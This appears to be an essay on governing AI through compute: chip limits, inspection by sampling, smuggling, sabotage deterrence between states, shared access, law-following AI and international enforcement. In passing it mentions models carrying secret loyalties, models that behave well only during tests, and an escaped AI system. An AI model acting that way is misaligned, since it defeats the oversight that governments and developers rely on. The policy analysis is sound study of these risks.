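A government that wanted to stop or slow a company could start with its chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why chips are easier to govern than data or algorithms. Only a few companies can make the best chips, sellers can refuse to supply them, officials can count them, and large data centres are hard to hide, partly because they use so much power. If each chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, 100,000 chips use 140 megawatts, enough for more than 100,000 American homes.

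Limiting a company's chips could greatly slow its research. In the equation for fully automated research, the number of AI researchers is proportional to the number of chips. If λ is 1, a company with a tenth of the chips takes ten times as long over each doubling. In the λ = 1 version of the accelerating example, progress would then take about 19 years to become ten times as fast, instead of 23 months. Progress would still accelerate, because the limit does not change r, but governments would have time to respond. However, an otherwise equal rival that ignored the limit would complete each doubling in a tenth of the time taken by a company that complied.

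Verifying a limit is harder than setting one, because the same chips can switch between serving customers and running research. Inspectors cannot tell from electricity use what the chips are being used for. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are working on. The developer would give inspectors a record of the model's training, and the inspectors would rerun parts of that training to check whether the results matched the snapshots.

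Inspectors would not have to check every chip. If a share f of the chips is doing forbidden work, the chance of catching at least one of them in a random sample of n is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 10% of chips are being used to break an agreement, a random sample of 44 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. If the share is 0.1%, inspectors need to sample about 4,600 for the same chance. These figures assume that checking a chip always exposes a violation, which probably would not be true at first, because nobody has tested this kind of inspection at scale. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends several independent methods, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices and programmes for whistleblowers.

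Sampling also works only on chips that inspectors know about. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that smugglers took about 140,000 advanced chips into China in 2024, though the true number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The central estimate is more than eight times the number of chips Meta used for its large Llama 3 training run.

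The smugglers were evading American export controls, which have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. If these controls keep the Chinese government from automating its research, they could concentrate power in American companies instead by leaving them with fewer serious rivals. They also give China a strong reason to build its own chip industry, which would eventually weaken the controls.

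This risk would be smaller if the country that imposed the controls accepted similar limits at home. A cap on automated research everywhere would guard against domination by anyone, instead of protecting only the country that imposed it on foreigners.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival

States that cannot agree on limits might try to enforce them on one another. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* in 2025, under the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. States would have little reason to make an aggressive bid for sole control of advanced AI because they would expect rivals to sabotage the project. Those rivals might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs, move on to attacks on power supplies, and finally bomb the data centres.

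The threat works only if rivals can detect a bid for control before it succeeds. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that its capabilities are hard to assess. Hendrycks and his co-authors answer that states can rely on espionage, since AI companies employ many people and guard their secrets much less well than armies do. That is reasonable in 2026, but automated research would leave spies with fewer people to recruit.

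It is also unclear what would count as a bid. The share of its research that Anthropic left largely to AI rose sharply during 2026, but at no point was this obviously an act of aggression. The proposal's natural red line is AI systems carrying out AI research on their own, which Hendrycks and his co-authors call an intelligence recursion. But a company could keep a few people involved and say it had not crossed the line, and a state that waited for certainty might act too late.

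The greatest danger is that sabotage leads to war. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that a state might choose a limited attack because it expected the other side to limit its response too, but that expectation could be wrong. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to explain in advance how they would respond to each kind of provocation, and to build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. These measures would reduce the risk of misunderstanding, but they would also make states more willing to consider attacking data centres.

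This gets worse if the leader's AI is improving at defending networks. A cyberattack that would work this year might then fail next year, so rivals have a reason to strike early. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think preventive war is particularly plausible when a country cannot credibly promise not to use its AI for domination. Even destroying a data centre would not destroy the ideas developed there or copies of the model stored elsewhere.

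Sabotage is therefore a poor substitute for an agreement, though the possibility of it may encourage countries to make one. Sabotage also does not protect countries too weak to threaten anyone, or citizens whose own government is taking control of the loop but has no ambitions abroad.

### Sharing AI and dividing authority

One protection within a country is to have several strong AI developers. A company that planted secret loyalties in its models would then risk a competitor finding them. Competition authorities could block mergers between leading developers, and armies could buy their AI from more than one supplier. But the companies would still race one another, and a government might take control of all of them.

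Chan, Winter and colleagues warn that a government could also misuse safety powers by slowing research at every company except the one it favours. A rule that applied the same published limits to every developer would make this harder to hide.

Giving many people access to capable models would spread power further. Chan and colleagues want citizens and civil society to have AI systems good enough to detect, document and challenge unlawful uses of AI. For example, if a government's AI produced a million pages of decisions, a newspaper would need a comparable system to find the illegal ones.

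But access also spreads the ability to do harm. Suppose a model could help its user start a pandemic, and each independent holder had a 1% chance of misusing it that way in a given year. With five holders, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 4.9%

With 100 holders it is about 63%. Defenders would have AI too, but it would help them more in some fields than in others. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders can both work at the speed of software. In biology, AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person at a time.

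The best compromise is probably to give most people access to AI models through a service that can refuse dangerous requests, and to reserve stronger versions for vetted users. The company running the service can also withdraw access, whereas nobody can recall weights that the public has downloaded. The weakness is that whoever runs the service decides who can use it. Opposition parties, courts and journalists would therefore need a legal right of access, which neither the government nor the company could take away.

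Another safeguard is AI that refuses illegal orders. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, argue that developers should design AI agents this way, particularly those that work for governments. Otherwise, a ruler could use "AI henchmen" that broke the law whenever told to. Law-following AI would try to reproduce in machines the kind of refusal that helped defeat the Soviet coup of 1991.

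This protection depends on both the law and the training. A ruler who controls the legislature can make a purge legal. A developer might fail to train the model properly, and anyone who can retrain it can remove the refusal. Courts cannot easily tell whether a model obeys the law or merely behaves well during tests.

Dividing authority could make up for some of this. One office could own a fleet of military robots, another could hold the codes that activate them, and a third could approve changes to their software. The last job may matter most, because anyone who can update every robot's software without permission effectively commands them all. Chan and colleagues also suggest AI tools that strengthen the checks between branches of government. A legislature with its own AI, bought from a different supplier, would not have to rely on the executive's account of what the executive's systems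 were doing.

### Statements and commitments in 2026

Domestic rules cannot stop another country from taking the lead, and the fear of falling behind makes strict rules unpopular. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a game to show how supporters of a race see the problem. If neither of two countries races, each gets 3 points. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country scores higher by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if neither had.

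Katzke and Futerman argue that this gets the game wrong. A race could start a war or produce an AI system that nobody controls, and even a successful one would give enormous power at home to whoever commanded the winning AI. Suppose these dangers reduce the value of racing alone from 4 to 2 and of racing together from 2 to 1. If a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, then on average

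holding back gives 3p

racing gives 2p + (1 − p) = p + 1

Holding back is now better whenever p is above ½. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show why inspections matter. Each country wants to hold back as long as it can be fairly sure the other is too.

Katzke and Futerman think verification is feasible because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and would be separate from the rest of the economy. That looked more plausible in 2024. By 2026, companies were using closely related models for both customers and research, often on the same kinds of chips, so inspectors would have to look inside ordinary commercial data centres.

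The United States and China have talked about AI but have not agreed to anything like this. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the United States announced regular talks and a channel for AI incidents after a summit in September 2026. The channel could help if, for example, an escaped AI system looked like a deliberate attack.

In November Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In its account of the talks, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written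 statement from the talks included this.

A binding commitment would define a violation and specify who may look for violations and what happens if they find one. The 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles did much of this. For up to 13 years, it let each country station inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories to examine what came out of the gate. The United States still withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating. Nothing announced in Shenzhen gives either country the right to inspect any data centres.

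On 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

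The G20 is a sensible place to seek the compact, since both the United States and China are members. But its declarations are not binding, so the compact would constrain a company only if countries wrote it into their own laws. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham has indicated international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law. Waiting may make common rules easier to agree on, but it leaves Britain without such a law for now.

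### A body strong enough to stop everyone

An effective international agreement would need an enforcer, and an enforcer strong enough to stop every company and government might end up controlling the loop itself. The same worry about a powerful enforcer dates back to the Baruch Plan of 1946.

A body that can only halt one step of the loop is much less dangerous than one that can run every step. For example, an agency that could switch off large data centres, but had no research chips, factories or army of its own, could not invent anything or occupy territory. It would become dangerous if it could grant exemptions, because one party might then continue its research while everyone else had to stop. Its rules should therefore allow no exemptions, even for the agency itself or the countries that fund it.

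Voting rules can help only up to a point, because requiring more countries to agree makes the agency's power harder to abuse but its proper use easier to block. Suppose n countries share control and k of them must agree before the agency shuts anything down. Then k countries acting together can abuse the power, and n − k + 1 can block its proper use. With five countries and a threshold of three, it takes three countries to do either. If all five must agree, abuse requires all five to conspire, but any one country can block a shutdown to protect its own companies.

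If years of AI progress happened in weeks, the members of any such arrangement might have to let officials act first and vote later, or let an AI system decide. An agency that monitored millions of chips would in any case need AI to read the records. If one of the companies under inspection supplied that AI, it would be helping to inspect itself.
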